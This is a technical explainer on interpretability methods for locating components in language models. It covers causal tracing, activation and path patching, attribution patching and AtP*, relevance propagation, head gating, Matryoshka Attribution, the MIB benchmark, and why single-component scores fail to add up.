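Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used denoising to look for where a model retrieves facts. Their method, causal tracing, starts with a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". It corrupts the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, which removes much of the model's information about the subject. The researchers then restore the residual stream at one position and layer, and measure how much of the right answer's probability returns.

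Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the stream at the subject's last token, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. Restoring it in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a large effect, as expected, because the model is about to produce its answer there. Meng and colleagues considered the strong effect in the middle layers the real discovery.

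The researchers restored FFN and attention outputs separately. At the subject's last token, restoring FFN outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. They then restored the residual stream while holding the FFN layers at that position to their corrupted outputs. Restoring it at the lowest layers now had no effect, while restoring it at higher layers worked almost as well as before. Holding attention to its corrupted outputs did not have this effect. Restoring the stream at early layers seems to work only if the middle FFN layers can process the restored values.

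From this they proposed that the middle FFN layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They then changed facts by editing FFN weights, but successfully editing a fact is not the same as locating it.

### How the corruption and the metric change the result

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda repeated the factual recall experiment with different settings. Meng and colleagues had restored the FFN outputs of several adjacent layers at once. When Zhang and Nanda restored one layer at a time, the peak at layer 15 was fairly weak. Restoring groups of three, five or ten layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the same layers' separate effects. The original result is therefore evidence about the joint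 effect of a band of layers, not the effect of any one of them.

The type of corruption mattered even more. Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", so that they could swap the subject instead of adding noise to it. The peak in the middle FFN layers was two to five times as high with noise as with swaps, and with swaps it hardly stood out. But on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, the effects were more concentrated with swaps.

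The choice of output measure also changed where the fact appeared to be located. The subject's last token had 1.74 times the total effect of its middle tokens with noise and probability, the combination that Meng and colleagues used, but only 0.77 times their effect with noise and logit difference. The evidence that recall happens specifically at the subject's last token is therefore weaker than the evidence that it involves the middle FFN layers, and even the latter looks less clear when the subject is swapped for another instead of corrupted with noise.

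Zhang and Nanda use an experiment on the indirect object task to explain the difference between noise and swaps. GPT-2 small has three "name mover" heads, which attend to the right name and copy it to the output. On clean prompts, these heads gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. After a swap, they attended just as strongly to the other name, as they should. After noise, they split their attention, giving one name 0.26 and the other 0.21. The researchers also restored the earlier heads that direct the name movers' attention. On a scale where 1 is the clean result, this brought the logit difference back to 1.04 after a swap but only 0.49 after noise. The noise had evidently disrupted the mechanism as well as removed the information.

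Even with swaps, the heads an experiment can find depend on which word is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda detected at most one of the three name movers when they corrupted the second mention of the subject, whatever combination of corruption and metric they used. Almost every method found all three when they instead corrupted the first mention and the indirect object.

Probability has a further weakness as a measure, because it cannot fall below zero. In the swap experiment, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so a head that works against the answer couldn't score below −0.03. One such head, head 10 in layer 11, scored −0.022 and just missed the detection cut-off of −0.027. With a stronger corruption, the answer's probability fell to 0.0005 and both known opposing heads were no longer detected. The logit difference, which can go negative, still detected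 them.

Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words rather than adding noise where possible, and trying single layers before groups of layers. They tested models of up to 6 billion parameters, and only in the denoising direction.

### Path patching

Restoring or spoiling a head's output changes the input to everything after it, so the head's score combines its direct effect on the answer with its effect on later heads. Path patching separates these effects. The investigator chooses a receiver, such as the final logits or a later head, and changes the first head's output only along the direct route to that receiver, keeping the other attention heads in between at their original outputs. Everything after the receiver is then recomputed.

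Wang and colleagues used this method to trace the indirect object circuit backwards from the output, taking the replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names. With the logits as the receiver, changing any of three heads in layers 9 and 10, called name movers, sharply lowered the logit difference. Changing either of two other heads raised it, so those heads had been pushing the output away from the answer. The researchers then made the name movers' queries the receiver to find out what directs their attention, and found four earlier heads that steer it away from the repeated name. Wang and colleagues' definition of a direct route allows the effect to pass through FFN layers, so it excludes only the influence of other attention heads.

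Path patching shows which heads affect which others, but not what each head does. To check that the name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors for names through the heads' matrices and converted the results into logits. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) develops path patching into a general way to state and test claims about where a behaviour is located, and describes it as efficient enough for real models.

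### The cost of patching

After the initial clean and corrupted runs, activation patching takes one forward pass per component for each prompt pair. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and FFN layers, so testing them all on 500 pairs takes 78,000 patched runs. By the same count, the comparison that Jantsch and colleagues ran on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 1,024 heads and 200 prompts, would take 204,800 runs for a single narrow task. Scoring each head separately at each token position would multiply that number by the number of positions, and path patching also requires choosing a receiver for every head. In their survey of interpretability methods, Zhang and colleagues say that exhaustive searches of large models take a prohibitive amount of computation, and they suggest using gradients to narrow the search before patching the remaining components.

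The amount of computation is more manageable for a single disputed output. Patching every head of that Llama model on one loan file, for the one word "irregular", would take about a thousand runs. Writing the second file is harder, because it has to match the original token for token except in the fact under investigation. If the investigator replaces the missing salary payments with normal ones, the scores measure how the model handles the gap in payments. If the investigator keeps the gap but changes "parental leave" to another reason, the scores measure how the model handles the reason. The applicant's complaint involves both, and the highest-scoring heads could easily differ between the two experiments.

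### Activations the model never produces

A more basic objection is that patching can put a network into a state it would never reach on real text. The score might then describe how the model behaves when disturbed rather than how it normally works. Zero ablation and noise seem most likely to cause this, and the name movers' divided attention under noise is direct evidence of the problem. Researchers usually respond by using resampling or word swaps, because every activation these methods insert comes from a real prompt.

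Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show why this answer is incomplete in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's natural states fill a disc of radius 1, and a patch takes the first coordinate from the state (1, 0) and the second from the state (0, 1). Both states are natural, but the patched state, (1, 1), is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that enough such swaps will produce some states outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes. Restoring a head can similarly produce an unnatural state, because its clean output is combined with corrupted outputs from all the other heads.

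They also found that, in real models, three methods of altering internal vectors produced vectors further from natural ones than natural variation would explain. None of the three was the whole-head swap that most component scores use, so the size of the effect for that swap is still unknown.

A patch can put a model into an unnatural state without misleading the experimenter. Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if later layers ignore it, for instance because they respond only to whether a number is positive and the patch leaves its sign unchanged. Harmful departures activate a route that the model does not normally use. In their example, a small invented network labels its input A or B using three hidden units, one of which is silent for every natural input. When the experimenter adds the average difference between A and B to an input of type B, the label changes to A for one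 of the two B inputs, but only because the silent unit has switched on. Someone who checked only the label would wrongly conclude that they had found the network's normal way of recognising A.

The same network shows a risk of mean ablation. It gives both natural A inputs a positive score and labels them A. But it gives the average of those two inputs a score of exactly zero, so it does not label that average A.

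A patch can also appear harmless in one context but change the output in another. In an extension of the example, the altered state keeps its label in some contexts but gets a third label, C, in others where no natural state would get C. Grant and colleagues conclude that researchers should report how far their interventions move a model's states from the natural range, and should repeat the interventions in different contexts.

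They also offer a partial remedy for methods that learn which directions in a model's vectors to swap. They add a penalty during training when the swapped vector lands far from natural vectors with the same meaning. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the swapped vectors closer to natural ones without making the swaps less successful. In a synthetic task, the measured distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007. They caution that a smaller distance reduces the risk of activating an unused route but does not rule it out. The remedy doesn't transfer directly to ordinary head patching, which copies a whole output and has nothing to train.

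Swapping a component can put the model in an unnatural state, but how much this matters depends on the claim. The experiment still supports a supplier's claim that swapping a certain head removes the word "irregular" from a summary. To claim that the model normally uses that head to produce the word, the supplier also needs evidence that the swap did not activate some other route.

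## Fast estimates for thousands of components, and the benchmark that compares them

Exact patching takes one run per component, so it becomes impractical when an investigator wants more detail than whole heads and layers. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neurons to patch in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, when each neuron counts once for every position in a 1,024-token prompt. Researchers therefore estimate the effects from gradients or train a set of scores directly, and use exact patching only to check the results.

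### Attribution patching

Let $h$ be one component's output, and let $f(h)$ be the logit difference that the model reaches with that output in place and everything else computed from the clean prompt. Patching measures how far the logit difference falls when $h$ changes from its clean value to its corrupted value. If $f$ were a straight line, that drop would equal the change in $h$ multiplied by the slope. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, treats $f$ as if it were straight:

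$$f(h_{\text{clean}})-f(h_{\text{corr}})\;\approx\;(h_{\text{clean}}-h_{\text{corr}})\cdot\nabla f(h_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $\nabla f$ is the gradient, the slope of $f$ in each direction of the vector $h$. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training, finds it for every component in one backward pass. Two forward passes supply all the clean and corrupted outputs. Each prompt pair therefore needs three passes, however many components there are. Scoring every head of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 200 pairs takes 600 passes instead of 204,800.

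The estimate fails when the slope of $f$ changes between the two values of $h$. For example, $f(h)=\min(h,1)$ rises with $h$ until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. If the patch moves $h$ from 3 to 0, the output falls from 1 to 0, so the true effect is 1. But the slope at $h=3$ is zero, so attribution patching gives the component a score of 3 × 0 = 0. An investigator who started from the corrupted value, $h=0$, would overestimate the effect, because the slope there is 1 and the estimate is 3 × 1 = 3.

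Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, averages the slope along the whole path between the two values:

$$\text{score}=(h_{\text{clean}}-h_{\text{corr}})\cdot\int_0^1\nabla f\big(h_{\text{corr}}+t\,(h_{\text{clean}}-h_{\text{corr}})\big)\,dt$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest. Its average is 1/3, and 3 × 1/3 gives the true effect of 1. In practice, software samples the slope at a limited number of points, and each point requires another backward pass.

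| Method | Average slope | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at the clean value, $h=3$ | 0 | 0 |
| Slope at the corrupted value, $h=0$ | 1 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 points | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Integrated gradients, 100 points | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Integrated gradients, exact | 1/3 | 1 |

This exact result depends on changing only one component along the path. A popular version instead moves the input embeddings gradually from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. Every component then changes at once, so a component's score may not equal the effect of patching it by itself.

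### The repairs in AtP\*

Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching as a filter. They rank the components by estimated effect, then measure the exact effects by patching each component, starting from the top. This reveals estimates that were too high, but a component whose estimate was too low stays near the bottom of the list, where nobody checks it. Their 2024 method, AtP\*, therefore tries to prevent estimates that are wrongly close to zero.

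One cause of such estimates is saturated attention. Suppose a head chooses between two positions, and the first has a matching score 8 points higher. Softmax gives the first position 99.97% of the attention. If a patch to one key (the vector at an earlier position that is compared with the query) removes the 8-point lead, that share falls to 50%. But because softmax is almost flat at the starting point, the gradient estimate is a fall of only 0.3 percentage points. AtP\* recalculates the softmax with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only for what comes afterwards. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

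The repair applies only to the softmax that the patched query or key enters directly. In the indirect object circuit, early heads act by changing where later heads attend. When an investigator scores an early head's whole output, the estimate still uses a gradient to approximate the later head's softmax, and saturation there could hide the early head's effect.

Cancellation between direct and indirect effects is the other cause. In an invented 12-layer model, a component raises the logit difference by 2.0 directly and lowers it by 1.9 through one later layer, for a true effect of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by just 5%, the estimate becomes 2.0 − 1.995 = 0.005, a twentieth of the true value. AtP\* computes the estimate once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. The estimate is 2.0 when the blocked layer is the one that carries the indirect effect,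 0 when it is the component's own layer, and 0.005 for each of the other ten. AtP\* then adds up the absolute values and divides by one less than the number of layers, giving 2.05/11, or about 0.19. That is almost twice the true effect, but it moves the component far enough up the list for someone to patch it.

In tests on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than alternatives such as patching random groups, and AtP\* improved on it. It was only somewhat less effective on two unrelated passages of text than on carefully matched prompts. Blocking layers takes one backward pass per layer, and it helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to differ from prompt to prompt.

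Kramár and colleagues also calculate an upper bound, at a chosen level of confidence, on the largest effect the filter may have missed. To do this, they patch random groups of the low-ranked components and compare the groups that contain a given component with those that don't. A supplier could make a list of important components more informative by including this bound. However, the calculation assumes that the effects of components in a group roughly add up.

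### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backwards from the output, but it divides up the score of the chosen answer. It splits the score among the inputs to the last operation in proportion to what each contributed, then splits those shares the same way at every earlier operation. The shares always add up to the original score. A proportional split doesn't work when two quantities are multiplied together, as attention weights and the vectors they apply to are. A version called AttnLRP gives each quantity half of the share. Another, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as fixed and gives the whole share to the vectors.

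*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, BlackboxNLP workshop, 2025) shows that halving can give the same function different scores depending on the order of multiplication. Its example multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. A program that computes (2 × 3) × 4 gives half of the 24 to the 4 and splits the rest equally between the 2 and the 3, so the scores are 6, 6 and 12. A program that computes 2 × (3 × 4) produces scores of 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out scores, which measure the change when one input is removed, don't depend on the order, because setting any of the three numbers to zero removes the whole 24.

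They then compared both versions with leave-one-out scores for the input words of BERT, an older language model, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. On short reviews, the correlation with leave-one-out was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP. On longer reviews, the two were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. Integrated gradients had correlations close to zero on both sets. You and colleagues attribute much of AttnLRP's error to the way it passes relevance through softmax.

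This is good evidence against treating propagated relevance as a substitute for removing words, but weaker evidence about heads and FFN layers, which the experiment did not score. Another version, RelP, changes how gradients pass backwards through the model, so it can replace integrated gradients in existing software. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests it as that replacement on circuits in Llama 3.1.

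### Learned gates for attention heads

Researchers can train adjustable controls over all components together instead of estimating each component's effect separately. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each attention head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts only the gates to make the model predict the text of a chosen task as well as possible.

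Training on prediction alone leaves some gates ambiguous. A gate might stay open because the task needs the head, or because closing it makes no difference. Nam and colleagues therefore fit the gates twice from a common starting point. One fit includes a small push towards opening every gate, and the other a small push towards closing them. They call the resulting values $G^+$ and $G^-$. A head that matters resists the push, while one that doesn't matter follows it. The values in this table are invented:

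| Class of head | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score for the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating: removing it harms the task | 0.97 | 0.95 | $G^-$ = 0.95 |
| Interfering: removing it helps the task | 0.04 | 0.02 | $1-G^+$ = 0.96 |
| Irrelevant: removing it changes little | 0.98 | 0.03 | $G^+(1-G^-)$ = 0.95 |

Nam and colleagues tested four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and checked the classes of heads by ablation. Closing the gates of facilitating heads made the right text less probable, closing those of interfering heads made it more probable, and closing those of irrelevant heads had little effect. With a threshold of 0.5, about a quarter of the heads were facilitating for syntax and commonsense questions and nearly two-thirds were irrelevant, while for mathematics 52.6% were facilitating and 39.0% were irrelevant.

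However, a head's class can change from one fit to another. Across all the tasks, 84% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one of ten fits from different random starts. In the syntax task, no more than 1.5% of any model's heads were facilitating in all ten fits, compared with 18% to 38% in mathematics. Nam and colleagues infer that a model contains several overlapping sets of heads that can each do a task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. On this evidence, one fit can identify a set of heads that is enough for the task, but several fits would be needed to call a particular head "irrelevant".

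The method can also separate two ways of giving a model the same task. In one experiment, the researchers trained the gates to preserve performance when a prompt contained examples and destroy it when the prompt contained an instruction. They then tested the gates on turning singular nouns into plurals, a task left out of the training. Accuracy with examples fell only from 98% to 92%, while accuracy with an instruction fell from 98% to zero. Training the gates to preserve performance with instructions instead worked less well. Those gates removed the ability to learn from examples, but also cut accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%.

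Gates have an advantage for long outputs because training can use every token of a worked solution or a paragraph. A bank could fit them to a collection of loan summaries without choosing a single word to analyze, such as "irregular". But the result would show which heads help write such summaries in general, and it would leave out the FFN layers, which have no gates here. Closing a gate is also a zero ablation, so it has the drawbacks of that baseline.

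### Matryoshka Attribution

Causal Head Gating does not fix how many heads stay active. Other methods for learning masks, or sets of gates, add a penalty to keep the number small, and they need a new training run for each size of circuit. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train one ranking for all sizes, named after Russian dolls that fit inside one another. Every component starts with a score of zero, and each training step goes as follows:

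1. Choose at random a budget $k$, the number of components that may keep their normal outputs, and a pair of clean and counterfactual prompts.
2. Convert each score $s_i$ into a mask value $\alpha_i=\sigma(s_i+c_k)$. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the same shift $c_k$ applies to every component, chosen so that the values sum to $k$.
3. Run the clean prompt. Give each component a blend of $\alpha_i$ parts of the output it computes and $1-\alpha_i$ parts of its output on the counterfactual prompt.
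4. Measure how well the blended model keeps the answer to the clean prompt, and adjust the scores along the gradient to improve the result.

This is how the mask would look for four components with invented scores:

| Score | Mask value, $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| −1 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| −3 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

Each column adds up to its budget, apart from rounding, and every value rises as the budget grows. A component that is mostly on in a small circuit therefore stays on in a larger one. After training, the investigator drops the blending, ranks the components by score and keeps the top $k$ intact. Only the order matters, because adding the same number to every score leaves the masks unchanged.

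Arora and colleagues prove that their method begins as a gradient estimate. The gradient in the first step matches attribution patching, except for a constant shift and the use of a blended run instead of the clean one. The average result of one step of simple training matches integrated gradients, again after a shift. Any advantage over those methods must therefore come from the later steps, in which each score is adjusted in response to the others. They also argue that a well-known impossibility theorem about integrated gradients does not apply to their method, because the method optimises the task directly.

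### How the benchmark works

These methods produce different rankings, and nobody knows the correct ranking for a real model. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares the methods by keeping the highest-ranked parts of a model, replacing everything else and checking how much of the behaviour remains. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion).

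The benchmark has four kinds of task: indirect object identification, addition and subtraction of numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt, and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). A multiple-choice question might be about the colour of a box that the prompt has just called brown. ARC is a set of school science questions with an easy part and a hard part. The benchmark includes a model on a task only if the model answers at least 75% of the questions correctly, which leaves 12 combinations of model and task. Anyone can submit scores to a public leaderboard, which tests them on prompts that entrants cannot see.

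Each prompt has a counterfactual partner with a different answer. The benchmark replaces every component outside the circuit with its output on the partner prompt, and measures the logit difference $m$ between the two answers. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

$$\text{faithfulness}(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\emptyset)}{m(N)-m(\emptyset)}$$

where $N$ is the whole model and $\emptyset$ is the model with everything replaced. If the whole model has a logit difference of 3.0 and the fully replaced model −1.0, a circuit that reaches 2.0 has a faithfulness of 3/4, or 0.75. A circuit can also score more than 1. One that leaves out the heads working against the answer might reach 5.0, which gives 1.5.

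Testing only one circuit size would favour some methods, so the benchmark tests circuits containing 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the model. Plotting faithfulness against size gives a curve, which Mueller and colleagues summarise in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, and zero is best.

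CPR suits an engineer who wants to know which parts help a model do well, while CMD suits an investigator who wants a small version of the model that behaves the same way, mistakes included. The investigator in the loan summary dispute wants to explain a phrase that may be wrong, so CMD is the more relevant measure.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD penalises a method when it finds components that work against the answer. Such components have large absolute scores, so they enter the circuit early and lower its faithfulness. The objection matters most when the goal is a list of influential components, because a circuit meant as a small copy of the model is worse if it behaves differently from the model.

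### Results by method

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report CPR on the hidden prompts as of November 2025. Many of the methods score connections, which are finer units than components. Each connection runs from one component's output to one later component's input. In the table, "IOI" is the indirect object task and a dash means no result.

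| Method | Unit scored | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Llama | Arithmetic, Llama | Multiple choice, Llama | Hard ARC, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | Component | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 1.69 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients | Component | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 1.87 | 0.26 |
| Attribution patching | Connection | 1.20 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | Connection | 1.85 | 2.08 | 0.99 | 1.05 | 0.98 |
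| Exact patching | Connection | 2.30 | – | – | – | – |
| Average of four methods | Connection | 2.43 | – | – | – | – |
| Integrated gradients, unstable connections removed | Connection | 1.89 | 2.39 | 1.04 | 1.22 | – |

Averaging the slope usually helps, and scoring connections usually works better than scoring components, as Mueller and colleagues had also found. The multiple-choice task is an exception to the second pattern. Arora and colleagues calculate that a random ranking gives a CPR of about 0.25, because faithfulness must rise to 1 once the circuit includes the whole model. The plain gradient ranking of heads and FFN layers, shown in the first row, was therefore hardly better than chance on four of these five tasks.

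Exact patching does not always score highest either. On the indirect object task, it scored higher than integrated gradients in GPT-2 but lower in Qwen, where it scored 1.21 and integrated gradients scored 1.63. Exact patching measures the effect of each connection alone, but the benchmark tests many connections together, so a ranking based on exact effects can do worse than one based on approximations.

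The strongest entries in the shared task combined or filtered existing scores. One team averaged three gradient methods with a learned mask. Another removed connections whose scores were positive on some samples of prompts and negative on others.

The same methods compare differently on CMD. On GPT-2's indirect object task, attribution patching and integrated gradients on connections both score 0.03, although their CPRs are 1.20 and 1.85. A curve that averages 1.85 cannot also average 0.03 away from 1, so the two measures must be computed on different circuits. Ranking components by absolute score adds the opposing ones early, while ranking by signed score adds them last. On hard ARC questions, attribution patching has the better CMD, at 0.18 compared with 0.22. The choice of counterfactual matters more than the choice between these two methods. On the GPT-2 task, attribution patching's CMD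 rises from 0.03 to 0.29 when it uses average outputs as the replacement.

The benchmark also includes a small model trained to contain a known circuit. On this model, each method is scored by the probability that it ranks a real connection above a false one. Attribution patching scored 0.73. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 when the path ran through the inputs and 0.81 when it ran through the activations. The inputs version had the best CPR on most tasks, but it was slightly worse than attribution patching at finding the known circuit's connections.

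### The Matryoshka result and its metric

In September 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that their method, applied to connections, ranked first on the leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Its lead over the next-best entry ranged from 45.9% to 343.0% across the combinations of model and task. These figures are self-reported, and the leaderboard remains open to new entries. In their separate tests on public prompts, the method also outperformed every competing method they had tuned, for both components and connections.

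A circuit with a score of 5.6 behaves differently from the model. In the earlier example, where the whole model had a logit difference of 3.0 and the fully replaced one −1.0, an average faithfulness of 5.6 would mean an average logit difference of 21.4. The method has found the parts that push hardest towards the right answer and left out those that push against it. It was also trained to maximise the logit difference, which CPR rewards. That can't fully explain its lead, since two rival mask-learning methods had the same objective and did worse.

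Arora and colleagues themselves criticise the metric. The logit difference has no upper limit, so a very high faithfulness at one circuit size can hide a failure at another. CPR also measures area on a linear scale, although the circuit sizes are bunched near zero. Circuits containing 50% to 100% of the model take up half the width of the graph, while all those of up to 1% take up a hundredth. A method could therefore score well even if it failed completely on the circuits small enough for people to study.

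They also propose compactness, a measure that counts how often the right answer stays ahead of the counterfactual one. A larger lead doesn't raise the score, and each doubling of circuit size has equal weight, so small circuits count for much more. On compactness, Matryoshka Attribution beats integrated gradients for some kinds of unit and is slightly behind for others. Training with more small budgets puts it ahead but lowers its CPR. Its advantage is therefore much smaller when the aim is a short list of components that preserves the answer.

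### Disagreement over FFN layers

Arora and colleagues also compared how the methods rank individual heads and FFN layers. The weaker gradient methods' rankings differed clearly from Matryoshka Attribution's for the FFN layers, but not for the heads. Exact patching, AttnLRP and the learned masks gave rankings closer to Matryoshka's. For AttnLRP, this suggests that its poor match with leave-one-out scores for words does not extend to components.

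The size of the units may explain the disagreement. Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching only on small units. They repeat Nanda's suggestion that it may work less well on whole layers, such as FFN layers, where a patch makes a larger change and the effect is less likely to be linear. Ranking even one FFN layer too low could also badly damage a circuit. GPT-2 small depends on its first FFN layer for the indirect object task, so if a ranking put that layer near the bottom, every circuit too small to include it would perform poorly. This might account for some of the near-random scores in the benchmark, although nobody has tested it directly.

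An investigator can avoid this problem with little extra compute. Llama-3.1-8B has only 32 FFN layers, so using exact patching on all of them adds 32 runs per prompt pair. The investigator can then use the fast estimate to narrow down the 1,024 heads, where the methods mostly agree.

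## Why single-component scores do not add up

Suppose a language model writes "irregular" in a loan summary whenever at least one of two attention heads, A and B, carries the gap in salary payments to the final position. The heads are redundant, because either is enough. In a second model, the word appears only if both heads carry their part of the information, so they are jointly necessary. Count the output as 1 if the word appears and 0 if it doesn't. When both heads are active, four ways of scoring them give these results for each head:

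| Rule | Redundant heads | Jointly necessary heads |
|---|---|---|
| Removal: the loss when only this head is switched off | 0 | 1 |
| Restoration: the gain when only this head is switched on | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1 |

Both models have one unit of output to explain, but the removal scores add up to 0 for the redundant heads and 2 for the jointly necessary heads. The restoration scores add up to 2 and 0, respectively.

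Removal applies the but-for test from law, under which a head counts as a cause if the word would not have appeared without it. If heads A and B are redundant, the word still appears when either one is switched off, so neither counts as a cause, even though switching off both would have removed the word. The same problem arises in law when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Restoration tests whether a head is enough by itself to produce the word. By that test, each redundant head counts as a full cause, and neither of the jointly necessary heads counts as one.

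The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in the 1950s, is a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings. Computing it here means switching the heads on one at a time, crediting each with the change in output, and averaging over all possible orders. The first head switched on gets the whole unit of credit if the heads are redundant, and the second gets it if they are jointly necessary. Each head comes first in half of the orders, so its average is 1/2 in both models. The two scores add up to the whole unit, but they do not show whether the heads are redundant or jointly necessary.

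In 2004, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed the degree of responsibility, which equals $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes that would make the output depend on this component. For a redundant head, $k$ is 1, because the other head must be removed first. For a jointly necessary head, $k$ is 0. In their example, if a candidate wins a vote 6–5, each supporter is fully responsible, since any one of them could have reversed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, each supporter has a responsibility of 1/6, since five others would have to switch sides first. Several components can each be fully responsible, so their responsibilities don't have to add up to 1.

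Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, because blame also depends on what an agent believed when acting. An engineer who knew that two heads carried the same information and disabled only one could be blamed in this sense, but the concept hardly applies to a head.

The distinction matters for repairs. An engineer who wants to stop the model from writing "irregular" has to disable both heads in the first model, but can disable either one in the second. Adding redundant heads makes each one look less important, even though the group still controls the word. With ten, each head has a removal score of 0 and a Shapley value and responsibility of 1/10.

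### The interaction term

In patching experiments, noising measures removal and denoising measures restoration. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove how the two are related. Let $Y(r,m)$ be the logit difference when one component has its value from prompt $m$ and the rest of the model runs on prompt $r$, with 1 for the clean prompt and 0 for the corrupted one. Then

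$$\text{PIE}=Y(0,1)-Y(0,0),\qquad \text{NIE}=Y(1,1)-Y(1,0)$$

$$\text{NIE}=\text{PIE}+\text{INT},\qquad \text{INT}=Y(1,1)-Y(0,1)-Y(1,0)+Y(0,0)$$

Denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE). Noising, the more common experiment, measures the natural indirect effect (NIE). The interaction term (INT) is how much the component's effect changes when the rest of the model switches from the corrupted prompt to the clean one.

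In the earlier invented example, the head patched in both directions has a PIE of 2.0 and an NIE of 0.5, so its INT is −1.5. For the heads at the start of this section, INT is −1 if they are redundant and +1 if they are jointly necessary.

Components interact because each one's output reaches later layers mixed with everything else in the residual stream. Patching a component changes what it adds but leaves the rest of the stream as it was. The later layers then respond to the combination, usually nonlinearly.

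Vaidyanathan and colleagues give two conditions, either of which makes the term zero. One is that changing the prompt leaves either the component's output or everything that bypasses it unchanged. The other is that the two changes have separate effects on the output that simply add, as they do when all the later processing is linear. If $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output and $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses it, then

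$$\text{INT}=\delta_M^{\top}\,\bar H\,\delta_B$$

where $\bar H$ is a matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the output curves, averaged over the region between the four runs. A product is the simplest example. If the output is $m\times b$, and the prompt change moves $m$ from 1 to 3 and $b$ from 0 to 2, the interaction is 2 × 2 = 4. With both changes half as large, it would be 1. Similar prompts should therefore produce little interaction.

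Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by ranking all of a model's heads by average NIE and again by average PIE. In one task, the prompt has the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and the model should complete it with a number above 32. In the corrupted prompt, the first year ends in 01.

| Task | Change to the prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
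| Indirect object | The two names swap | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Later year | The first year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Later year | The first year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

It hardly matters which experiment the investigator runs when the correlation is 0.996, but at 0.10 the two rankings have almost nothing in common, even though both come from exact patching of the same model on the same prompts. In 2020, Vig and colleagues assumed that interactions were absent because the two effects nearly matched for heads on their pronoun sentences. A near match is expected when the prompts differ only in "she" and "he", so their finding is weak evidence that interactions are absent for prompts that differ more.

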